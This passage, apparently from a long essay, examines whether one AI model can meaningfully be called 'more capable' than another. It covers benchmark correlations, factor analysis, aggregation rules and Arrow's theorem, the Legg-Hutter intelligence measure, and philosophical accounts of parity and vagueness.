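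Burnham's second component was much weaker, on the borderline of what random data would produce. It gave positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and GPT-5 had the lowest, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". A year later, Astra led Fable on FrontierMath Tier 4 and Fable led in software engineering, which fits the same pattern. A component that explains little of the variation among all models can still matter a lot to someone choosing between Astra and Fable.

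Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the highest share, 90%, with 19 models and five benchmarks. When he removed the first component, seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor, but most of it is a mathematical result of removing the component. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above zero on one has to be below zero on others. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

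The pattern of the leftover correlations, more than their average, suggests two groups of abilities, although 19 models is a small sample. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, at 0.59, and so did school arithmetic and coding, at 0.53.

### From a correlation to a pair of models

A share of variation describes a whole population of models, while "A is more capable than B" is about two of them. Epoch AI has published figures that make it possible to get from one to the other. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79 if they belonged to the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 if they belonged to different ones. (Epoch's notes on its analysis swap the two figures, but its main summary gives them in this order, which is also the more plausible one.)

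If scores on two benchmarks follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a rank correlation ρ fixes how often a random pair of models changes places:

r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

share of pairs reversed = arccos(r) / π

A ρ of 0.79 corresponds to an r of about 0.80, and about 20% of pairs of models then change order between two benchmarks. A ρ of 0.68 corresponds to an r of about 0.70, and about 25% of pairs change order. Both percentages are close to the 24% that Zhang and colleagues observed before they gave their models equal preparation. When two benchmarks have an r of 0.70, the first component captures 85% of the variation in scores, even though about a quarter of the pairs change order.

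Whether a particular pair reverses depends mainly on how close the two models are. If A leads B by d standard deviations on the first benchmark, the same assumptions give the chance that B leads on the second:

Φ(−rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| A's lead on the first benchmark, in standard deviations | Chance of reversal, same category (ρ = 0.79) | Chance of reversal, different categories (ρ = 0.68) |
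|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 37% |
| 1 | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 3% | 8% |

A model that leads another by two standard deviations on one benchmark will usually lead on a second, even in a different field, but a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation predicts the second result barely better than chance. Some reversals in the order would be due to noise and others to real differences between the models, and the correlation between the benchmarks can't separate them.

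The models people most want to compare are usually in or near the top row. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ten best models at the time were all within about 0.2 of one another, which is less than a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Why old models make the correlations look stronger

A benchmark correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Take an invented case with equal numbers of old and new models. The old ones average 30% on both a coding test and a law test, and the new ones average 70%. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two tests correlate at only 0.2. The variance within a generation is then 10², or 100, and the covariance, which measures how far the two scores move together, is 0.2 × 100, or 20. Pooling the generations adds 400 to both, because each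 generation's average is 20 points from the overall average of 50. The correlation for the pooled models is

(20 + 400) / (100 + 400) = 0.84

The high correlation between the two tests comes mostly from new models beating old ones at everything, so it doesn't show that the tests measure almost the same thing. Among models of the same generation, the correlation is 0.2. If the scores follow bell curves, then in about 44% of pairs from the same generation, the model that scores higher on one test scores lower on the other.

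Real data have this problem too. Epoch AI notes that results for one of its measures, the length of task a model can complete, range from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark in the comparison, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those on other benchmarks.

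Krakauer measured the size of the effect in his own data. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. When he subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations remained positive, so progress over time explains some of the general factor but not all of it. He also analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks:

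| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer connects the drop from 92% to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This is a reasonable guess, since reasoning models improved some abilities far more than others. But the last row contains only four models, which can produce at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the data are too few to confirm a second factor. When he instead added the models one at a time to a growing pool, the first component still accounted for 93% of the variation at the end, but the differences between old and new models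 obscured any change among the newest.

### What the common factor might be

Burnham asks whether the general component is "deep" or "contingent". If it is deep, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. If it is contingent, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. The scores would look much the same either way. Burnham gives an example for each. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, which suggests separate abilities. Early language models learned to predict text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which suggests a shared one.

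Burnham thinks Claudiness is a little evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be better evidence, though the spending would also make sense if that training carried over to other tasks. He proposes finding a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

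The common cause may also be something other than an ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies often stands in for model size, which is not itself an ability, though larger models tend to do better at most things. When Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores, the dominant factor disappeared. The statistical model also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on size and principal components. Ilić and Gignac had also found that larger models had higher general factor scores, with diminishing returns.

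There may be more than one broad factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A single index of reasoning could therefore miss much of what makes one model more creative than another. But fluid reasoning is only one part of general capability, so the creativity factor might still depend on model size or something else the models share.

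What "more capable" can mean depends on which explanation is right. In a deep world, it could refer to the underlying ability, and a new benchmark would provide more evidence about that ability. In a contingent world, a general index summarises the benchmarks used to build it. The index may rank today's models well, but if developers began to specialise, scores on those benchmarks could stop being correlated, and the index would no longer measure anything.

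One response is to use more numbers. In 2026, outside researchers extended the ECI so that every test-taker has four abilities and each benchmark draws on them in different proportions. They also included data on people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse is true for many models. A single scale can't produce both orders of difficulty. The researchers labelled the four abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests.

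The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-number version did, although some of that improvement may be due to the people rather than to differences between AI models. The data support having more than one axis better than they support these particular four. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that a new release in a family of models usually improves on the last.

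## Combining several dimensions into one ranking

A single ranking requires an aggregation rule, which turns the models' levels on all the dimensions into one overall order, whether capability has four dimensions, ten or eighteen. The most familiar rule is to average each model's scores, but averages make sense only for some kinds of numbers.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Finishing places in a race are ordinal: they show who beat whom, but the gap between first and second may be a tenth of a second or a minute. Celsius temperatures are on an interval scale, where differences are also meaningful, so the rise from 20° to 40° is twice the rise from 10° to 20°. But 20° is not twice as hot as 10°, because the zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68° and 50°. Length is on a ratio scale, which has a real zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre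 one in any unit.

In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) define each scale by the ways its numbers can be changed without losing information.

| Scale | Harmless changes | A statement the scale supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | A is better than B at mathematics |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a above zero | A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C |
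| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a above zero | A is twice as good as B at mathematics |

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the ability a test measures is usually not on a ratio scale, even though the number of correct answers is. Someone who gets six out of ten in mathematics is probably better at it than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. The test may measure its subject imperfectly, and the subject may be only loosely related to what people care about. Scores often still rank people correctly despite both problems, but they don't show how large the differences are. Running speed, for example, is on a ratio scale, and faster footballers are better if all else is equal, but footballing ability doesn't rise in proportion to speed.

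Lewis applies the argument to a well-known measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 reached 719. If minutes were units of capability, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. The increase looks less dramatic on a logarithmic scale, and Lewis thinks the choice between the two scales is a matter of interpretation.

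This is mainly a problem for claims about how fast AI is improving. "A is better than B at mathematics" needs only an order. An average needs more, as two invented models show:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, percentage correct | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B, percentage correct | 70 | 52 | 61 |
| A, log-odds | 1.39 | −0.41 | 0.49 |
| B, log-odds | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Many statistical models of test scores use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Percentages and log-odds both put A ahead in mathematics and B ahead in coding. But B has the higher average percentage, while A has the higher average log-odds. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, neither average is the correct one.

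Lewis allows that people can often do slightly more than put things in order, because they can tell that some gaps are larger than others. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly much larger than the first. People can compare some gaps between AI models in the same way, but such judgements are too coarse to separate models with averages of 60 and 61.

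### Counting the dimensions on which each model leads

A more cautious rule compares two models only by their order on each dimension and ranks the model that leads on more dimensions higher. This rule doesn't depend on how testers scale the scores, but it can fail in another way.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
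| C | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |

A beats B in mathematics and writing, B beats C in mathematics and coding, and C beats A in coding and writing. A is therefore better than B on most dimensions, B is better than C, and C is better than A, while their averages tie. A buyer who started with C could switch to B, then to A, then back to C, and each new model would be better than the last on two of the three dimensions.

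*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a cycle in real results on a formal logic test. GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. The researchers searched combinations of three measures and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark that includes the logic test.

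Cycles are still the exception. Across almost 200,000 combinations of models, measures and subjects, the majority rule gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, and did so 80.84% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. However, the accuracy measures were bound to agree, because they were variants of one another that differed in how strictly they matched a model's answer to the correct one. The efficiency measures, speed and brevity, are not obviously parts of capability. These figures therefore don't show how often comparing models on mathematics, coding and writing would produce a cycle.

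Single-peakedness is one condition that rules out cycles. It holds if the models can be put in an order where, on every dimension, performance falls on either side of that dimension's best model. Ordering them by size might work, if the smallest are fastest and the largest most accurate. With only three models, the condition amounts to one of them never coming last on any dimension. In the invented example, C comes last in mathematics, A in coding and B in writing, so no order works.

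### Arrow's theorem with dimensions as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that no method of combining voters' preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply his theorem to words such as "healthy" and "athletic" by treating each dimension as a voter that ranks the things under comparison. For AI models, the conditions are these:

| Condition | What it requires of the rule |
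|---|---|
| Order only | The rule uses the models' order on each dimension, but not the size of any lead, and makes no comparisons between dimensions |
| Full ranking | Of any two models, one is at least as capable as the other, and if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C |
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible set of levels |
| Weak Pareto | If A is better than B on every dimension, A ranks above B |
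| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on the levels of A and B |
| No dictator | There is no dimension on which a lead always guarantees a higher overall rank |

If there are at least three models and two dimensions, no rule meets all six conditions.

The cycle helps show why. Suppose a rule ranks one model above another whenever it leads in both mathematics and coding, whatever happens in writing. B leads C in both, so B ranks above C. Now compare A with C. If A ranks above C, a lead in mathematics alone is enough, because C leads in coding and writing. If A doesn't rank above C, then C is at least level with A, so B must rank above A. But B leads A only in coding, so a lead in coding alone is enough. Either way, a lead on one dimension outweighs deficits on the other two.

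Because the rule uses only the order on each dimension and ignores other models, it must rank those two models the same way whenever the dimensions divide over them in the same way. The full proof extends this result to every pair of models, which makes the dimension a dictator. It also shows that, under the other conditions, some group smaller than the full set of dimensions always has the power that mathematics and coding had in this example.

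If all six conditions applied to "capable", one model could be more capable than another at something, but never overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible for most words with several dimensions, because people use them successfully without restricting them to one dimension. This reply is weaker than it looks for AI models, because people may succeed mostly in easy cases, such as comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with the random model UNIFORM, where Weak Pareto already gives the answer. Success in those cases doesn't show that any rule ranks Astra against Claude Fable 5.2.

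### What it costs to drop a condition

Weak Pareto is the hardest condition to give up, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden call it "almost incontestable". Letting one dimension be a dictator is hardly better. If that dimension were mathematics, a model that scored a tenth of a point higher on it would outrank another model even if it could barely write a sentence.

Restricting the domain is more promising, since some combinations of levels may never occur. D'Ambrosio and Hedden give the example of a person with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning, whom a rule for ranking people by intelligence might not need to cover. But the impossibility result still holds under various weaker assumptions about which combinations can occur, and AI models can have profiles, like GPT-5's, that nobody would expect in a person.

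Dropping completeness, the requirement to rank every pair, would allow a rule that ranks models by dominance alone. Such a rule leaves a great many pairs unranked, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that gaps are so widespread in ordinary comparisons.

Giving up transitivity allows majority rule, with dimensions as the voters. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule based on order alone that always produces a result, treats all options alike, treats all voters alike, and breaks a tie as soon as one voter shifts. But the reason to treat voters alike is fairness, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that we don't owe fairness to dimensions. If mathematics matters more than limericks, a good rule should treat them differently.

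Cycles can also leave no best model, although a buyer can often manage without a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other model. If there isn't one, they suggest looking for the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. The majority rule gave a consistent ranking on 40 datasets, a clear winner on another 21, and a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19.

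D'Ambrosio and Hedden are most sympathetic to giving up the order-only condition. A rule can then use the sizes of leads, as a weighted average does. This requires at least an interval scale on each dimension and an exchange rate between dimensions. In the earlier example, A (80, 40) leads B (70, 52) by 10 points in mathematics and trails by 12 in coding. A therefore ranks higher only if a point in mathematics is worth more than 1.2 points in coding, and repeating the tests more carefully won't show whether it is.

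Multiplying the levels instead of adding them seems to avoid the problem. In what economists call a Cobb-Douglas rule, a model's total is

a₁^w₁ × a₂^w₂ × … × a_k^w_k

Here a₁ to a_k are the model's levels, and the exponents w₁ to w_k are the weights. Doubling every model's mathematics score multiplies all the totals by the same factor, so a change of units can't affect the order. Someone still has to choose the exponents, and the scores must be on ratio scales, which have a real zero. A zero on a benchmark seldom means a complete lack of ability, as Lewis notes, and where the zero is placed can decide the ranking. With both exponents set to one, A's total is 80 × 40 = 3,200 and B's is 70 × 52 = 3,640. Suppose each test had 100 questions, and the testers add 100 easy coding questions that both models answer correctly. The coding scores rise to 140 and 152, so A's total becomes 11,200 and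 B's becomes 10,640, which puts A ahead.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden accept that dropping the order-only condition leaves many possible rules, and they take this as a sign that comparisons such as "healthier" are often vague.

### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

Many published rankings break the remaining condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. One common method ranks the models on each measure and then averages their ranks. Gordienko and colleagues did this for 15 models on a test of world history, using accuracy, speed and brevity, and Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Claude then fell below GPT-3.5 overall. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

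Rankings that use actual scores can have the same problem. Before averaging tests with different ranges, analysts often apply min-max normalisation, which gives the worst model on each test 0 and the best 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Take A (80, 40) and B (70, 52) again, and add a third model that is worse than both of them at both things.

| Third model's scores | A, normalised | A's average | B, normalised | B's average |
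|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in mathematics, 0 in coding | 1.00 and 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.83 and 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 60 in mathematics, 0 in coding | 1.00 and 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.75 |

B leads in the first row and A in the second, although neither model has changed. The method treats the full range of scores on one test as equal to the full range on the other. In the first row, 60 points in mathematics count as much as 52 in coding. In the second, 20 points in mathematics count as much as 52 in coding, so each point in mathematics counts three times as much as in the first row.

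It can be reasonable to let other models affect the exchange rate. If hundreds of good models all score between 60 and 80 in mathematics, a ten-point lead may be hard to achieve and deserve more weight. But the rate should then depend on the spread of all the scores, not just the lowest one. Testers can instead fix the two ends of the scale in advance, for example at the scores of a random guesser and a human expert. The order of A and B then doesn't depend on which other models are tested, but by choosing the ends, the testers have still chosen an exchange rate.

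### Dimensions on different kinds of scale

A buyer might know a model's place in a writing competition, its score on a general index and the length of the tasks it can complete. Competition place is ordinal, and task length is on a ratio scale. If the index has meaningful intervals, the buyer has to combine ordinal, interval and ratio scales.

Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about cases like this. Suppose that the dimensions fall into two or more groups, and that nobody can compare levels in one group with levels in another. Suppose also that the rule

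- gives a full ranking for every possible set of levels
- ranks a model higher if it is better on every dimension, and level if it is equal on all of them
- ignores irrelevant alternatives
- never reverses a clear verdict because of a tiny enough change in the levels
- gives the same ranking after any harmless change to a group's numbers.

Then the ranking depends on one group alone, and the other groups aren't used even to break ties. A buyer whose rule met these conditions would get the same ranking without the other groups' information.

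The buyer could avoid this result in several ways. They could keep only the order of the models on each dimension, but this discards information and leads back to Arrow's theorem. They could turn each model's place in that order into a number, for instance by counting how many models it beats, but Hedden and Nebel consider this arbitrary. Or they could let tiny changes reverse a verdict, so that one group of dimensions always comes first and the others only break ties. The smallest deficit in the first group would then outweigh any advantage in the others, which Hedden and Nebel find too extreme for many concepts.

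Hedden and Nebel's own solution is to reject the last condition on the list, because it confuses two kinds of change. If every number in a table of lengths doubles, the person measuring may have switched from inches to half-inches, or the objects may be twice as long. A ranking should not depend on the choice of units, but it may well depend on how long the objects are. The numbers alone don't show which change occurred, so Hedden and Nebel replace them with quantities that include their units, such as "two hours".

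Suppose model A scores 150 on an index and can complete two-hour tasks, while model B scores 156 and can complete one-hour tasks. Adding the two numbers gives 152 for A and 157 for B. Recording task length in minutes changes the totals to 270 and 216, which puts A ahead. A rule that counts each hour as ten index points gives A 170 and B 166 in either unit, because ten points an hour is one point for every six minutes.

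The rate for converting hours of work into index points has to come from what the speaker means by "capable", because the two units have no natural equivalence. Hedden and Nebel don't propose a rate for any concept, and they suspect that no single method suits every concept. They show only that Khmelnitskaya's theorem doesn't rule out a sensible combination.

### Universal intelligence and the reference machine

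Some researchers have tried to derive the weights from a general principle. The best-known attempt is a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. The score of an agent π is

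Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts eight times as much as one that needs 13. Nobody has to select the tests, since the sum includes all of them, and the weights follow from a general preference for simplicity. Putting every reward on the same scale also settles the exchange rates, although only by stipulation.

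The length of a program depends on the language, however. A language with a built-in command for sorting a list can express in one word what takes several lines in another. K is therefore defined only relative to a reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. Here is a toy version with two environments, in which A and B earn the same scores as before, as fractions of 1:

| | Length of mathematics program | Length of coding program | A's total | B's total |
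|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.113 | 0.104 |
| Second machine | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.075 | 0.087 |

On the first machine, A's total is 0.8/8 + 0.4/32, and A leads. On the second it is 0.8/32 + 0.4/8, and B leads.

A standard result is that changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator that lets one machine run the other's programs. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this is good enough for predicting a sequence of digits, because a different machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. It is less reassuring for a ranking, because a constant of 20 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a million.

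*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of machine can change the ranking. Hutter had earlier defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. The paper proves that with some other machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to 0 while other agents score almost 1. In the paper's example environment, AIXI's first action leads to no reward for ever, and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. If the measure's machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

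They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

Dominance doesn't help either, because Leike and Hutter showed that no agent dominates any other when the comparison covers all environments. If two agents ever act differently at a point where rewards still matter, some environment rewards the first one's choice and punishes the second's. A program that plays chess well therefore doesn't dominate one that moves at random, because some environments reward bad moves. People can say that one model is better at everything only because they ignore such environments. Legg and Hutter's measure includes them all, so it relies entirely on the weights to make the strange ones unimportant.

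Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but it is difficult to say what a natural one would be. In 2010, Markus Müller studied how easily universal machines simulate one another, hoping that a preferred set of weights would emerge, but there turned out to be none. Another idea is to accept only machines that need only a short translator to and from some standard machine. But someone must then choose the standard machine, and the test may not be strict enough. One of Leike and Hutter's bad machines can run the standard machine's programs with about ten extra bits, yet it makes AIXI stick to an arbitrary policy as long as the expected reward stays above a thousandth of the maximum.

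These worst-case results don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank Astra and Fable differently. Nobody can check by computing the full sum, because no program can compute K for every environment. If researchers identified a natural machine, there would be a much stronger case that the measure is neutral. Without one, choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights in an ordinary index.

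### The respect of comparison inside an index

Companies and journalists often quote an index to compare models without naming a dimension. But whoever built the index decided which tests to include and how large a gain on one makes up for a loss on another, even if they left the second decision to a statistical method. Those decisions specify a respect in which to compare models, just as "at coding" does. Chang calls such a respect a covering consideration. "Astra is more capable than Fable according to this index" is therefore a complete claim that anyone with the scores can check.

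Giving every test equal weight is also a judgement about how much each one matters to capability. That judgement may be right for one purpose and wrong for another. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that agility may count for less than speed and endurance when people call a horse athletic, but for more when they call a basketball player athletic. Similarly, a law firm and a games studio could agree on how two models scored on every test but disagree about which model is more capable, because they have good reasons to weight the tests differently.

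## Judging the claim when reasonable weightings disagree

Suppose that model A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in coding, while model B scores 70 and 75. Suppose also that the scores are accurate, that a point is worth the same on both scales, and that nothing else matters to how capable a model is. If mathematics has weight w and coding has the rest, A's total is 90w + 60(1 − w), or 60 + 30w. B's is 70w + 75(1 − w), or 75 − 5w. A therefore leads exactly when

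60 + 30w > 75 − 5w, which means w > 3/7

So A is ahead if mathematics gets more than about 43% of the weight.

Few people would accept every weight from 0 to 1 as a reasonable reading of "capable". An admissible weighting is one that the word's meaning and the context leave open. For people who want a model to check proofs, the admissible weights on mathematics might range from 0.6 to 0.9. All of these exceed 3/7, so "A is more capable than B" is true in their conversation, although nobody has named a dimension or settled on an exact weight. At a software firm, the range might be 0.1 to 0.4, which makes the same sentence false. In a conversation with no particular purpose, the range might be 0.3 to 0.7, which includes 3/7.

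A model can win on every admissible weighting without dominating its rival, that is, without matching or beating it on every dimension. If A's coding score rose from 60 to 67, A would still trail B in coding, but it would lead overall on every weighting from 0.3 to 0.7. Its lead would be smallest at 0.3, where A would score 73.9 and B 73.5.

With the original scores and the range from 0.3 to 0.7, the weightings disagree about which model is more capable. More testing won't help, because both models' levels are already known. Philosophers have several theories about such comparisons, which imply different verdicts on the sentence.

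### Why A and B are not simply tied

According to the incompleteness theory, A is more capable than B only if A leads on every admissible weighting. Here neither model does, so it is false that either is more capable than the other. It is also false that they are equally capable, so the ranking does not order this pair.

Philosophers have an argument against treating such cases as ties. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, traces this "small-improvement argument" to Ronald de Sousa and illustrates it with two careers, one in law and one in philosophy, neither of which is better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but doesn't necessarily make it better than the philosophical one. If the two had been exactly equal, it would have.

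The same argument applies to A and B. Let A+ be a version of A that scores 91 in mathematics instead of 90.

1. Neither A nor B is more capable than the other.
2. A+ is more capable than A, because it is better at mathematics and no worse at coding.
3. A+ is not more capable than B.

If A and B were equally capable, anything more capable than A would also be more capable than B. A+ is more capable than A but not more capable than B, so A and B are not equally capable.

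The extra point lowers the weight mathematics needs for A to lead from 3/7 (about 43%) to 5/12 (about 42%), so plenty of admissible weightings still favour each model. Even a perfect 100 in mathematics would lower it only to 1/3, and B would still lead at a weight of 0.3. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* explores versions of the argument that use huge improvements instead of small ones. These look more promising because a huge difference is harder to attribute to imprecise judgement.

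Someone could reject the first premise by saying that one model is more capable but nobody knows which. Chang replies that ignorance can't explain every case of this kind. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. This person doesn't seem to be ignorant of anything relevant, since the question is only how the drinks taste to them. For A and B, the only thing left to be ignorant of is the correct weighting, and anyone who believes there is one has to explain what makes it correct.

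### Parity as a fourth relation

Chang agrees that neither model is more capable than the other and that they aren't equally capable. But she denies that this makes them incomparable, because she thinks two things can also be "on a par".

Her argument starts with an easy comparison. If A's mathematics score were 69, B would be better at both things and therefore more capable, so the two models would be comparable. A's score could then be raised one point at a time. Chang finds it very hard to believe that such a small change in one respect could make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. After 21 steps A is back at 90, so A and B must still be comparable. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between them, a fourth must. In Chang's own example, Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. A long series of slightly better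 sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

Chang accepts that a small change can sometimes make incomparable things comparable. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, and that a society is better off only if someone gains and no one loses. If two people have well-being levels of (10, 9) in one state and (9, 10) in another, the states are incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second state to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than the first state, so one unit makes them comparable. Chang therefore limits her principle to cases in which people can balance one respect against another, rather than apply a rule like this one.

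That limit causes trouble for the argument about A and B. B leads on every weighting from 0.3 to 0.7 when A's mathematics score is 76, but when the score is 77, A leads at 0.7, by 71.9 to 71.5. If "comparable" means that the admissible weightings agree, a single point does change the models from comparable to not comparable. Chang could answer that agreement among weightings is just another rule, and that nobody believes the admissible range ends at exactly 0.7. But if the range has no exact end, the argument may seem convincing only because "comparable" is vague.

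Elson (2014) makes this objection in *Heaps and Chains*, arguing that Chang's chain has the structure of a sorites, the puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, although removing nearly all of them does not. He concludes that no argument of this type is likely to establish parity.

### Vagueness about what "capable" picks out

Another theory attributes the problem to vague language. "More capable" may be vague because its meaning doesn't fix how much mathematics counts, just as "bald" is vague because its meaning doesn't fix how many hairs a person must lose. D'Ambrosio and Hedden hold that a comparative with several dimensions is vague when the context leaves open more than one way to aggregate them. "A is more capable than B" is then determinately true if every admissible rule makes it true, determinately false if every rule makes it false, and indeterminate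 if the rules disagree, as they do here.

The vagueness theory and the incompleteness theory agree about every pair of models on which the weightings agree. When the weightings disagree, the theories differ about the denial "A is *not* more capable than B". It is true on the incompleteness theory, because the ranking has a gap there, but on the vagueness theory it is as indeterminate as the original claim. The theories also differ about "Either A is at least as capable as B, or B is at least as capable as A". On the vagueness theory this is true, because each weighting makes one half of it true, even though nobody can say which half. On the incompleteness theory it is false.

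D'Ambrosio and Hedden support the vagueness theory with a series of imaginary patients. Bill has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart. Every version of Suzy has slightly worse muscles and joints than Bill, and each has a slightly better heart than the one before. The first is plainly less healthy than Bill and the last is plainly at least as healthy, but no single step seems to make the difference, which is typical of vague words. Their framework still allows for incomplete rankings, because vagueness depends on how many rules are admissible, while incompleteness depends on whether a given rule ranks every pair. A comparative could therefore have either feature, both or neither.

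"More capable" may be vague even when the weights are fixed. At w = 0.43, A's total is 72.90 and B's is 72.85, and few people would call A more capable because of a 0.05-point lead. *Comparative vagueness* (2026) argues that comparatives can be vague about how much of a property it takes to make a difference, and that this vagueness is separate from doubt about dimensions, standards or measurement.

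Chang doesn't think vagueness explains hard comparisons. If Herbert is borderline bald and someone has to sort him into "bald" or "not bald", flipping a coin is acceptable, and two people who sort him differently don't really disagree. But it would be absurd to flip a coin over whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, because people can give reasons on either side. The same is true of weightings, since people also argue about whether originality matters more than clarity to philosophical talent.

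Some disagreements about AI models fit this description. One engineer may hold that mathematics deserves more weight because mathematical skill carries over to other work, and another may dispute the evidence for that. Neither is choosing arbitrarily. But if one has proofs to check and the other has software to write, they have nothing to argue about once each knows what the other wants. Chang also allows that some questions about what a comparison covers are merely verbal, such as whether fame during an artist's lifetime counts towards creativity. Whether "capable" includes understanding what a user wants may be another.

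### The case that every pair can be ranked

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that every comparative in ordinary language satisfies a principle they call Comparability. If two things are each at least as F as themselves, where F is any adjective that allows comparison, then at least one of them is at least as F as the other. The condition excludes things the adjective doesn't apply to. The square root of two is not as tall as itself, so the principle doesn't require ranking it against the Eiffel Tower. Models A and B are each as capable as themselves, so the principle applies to them.

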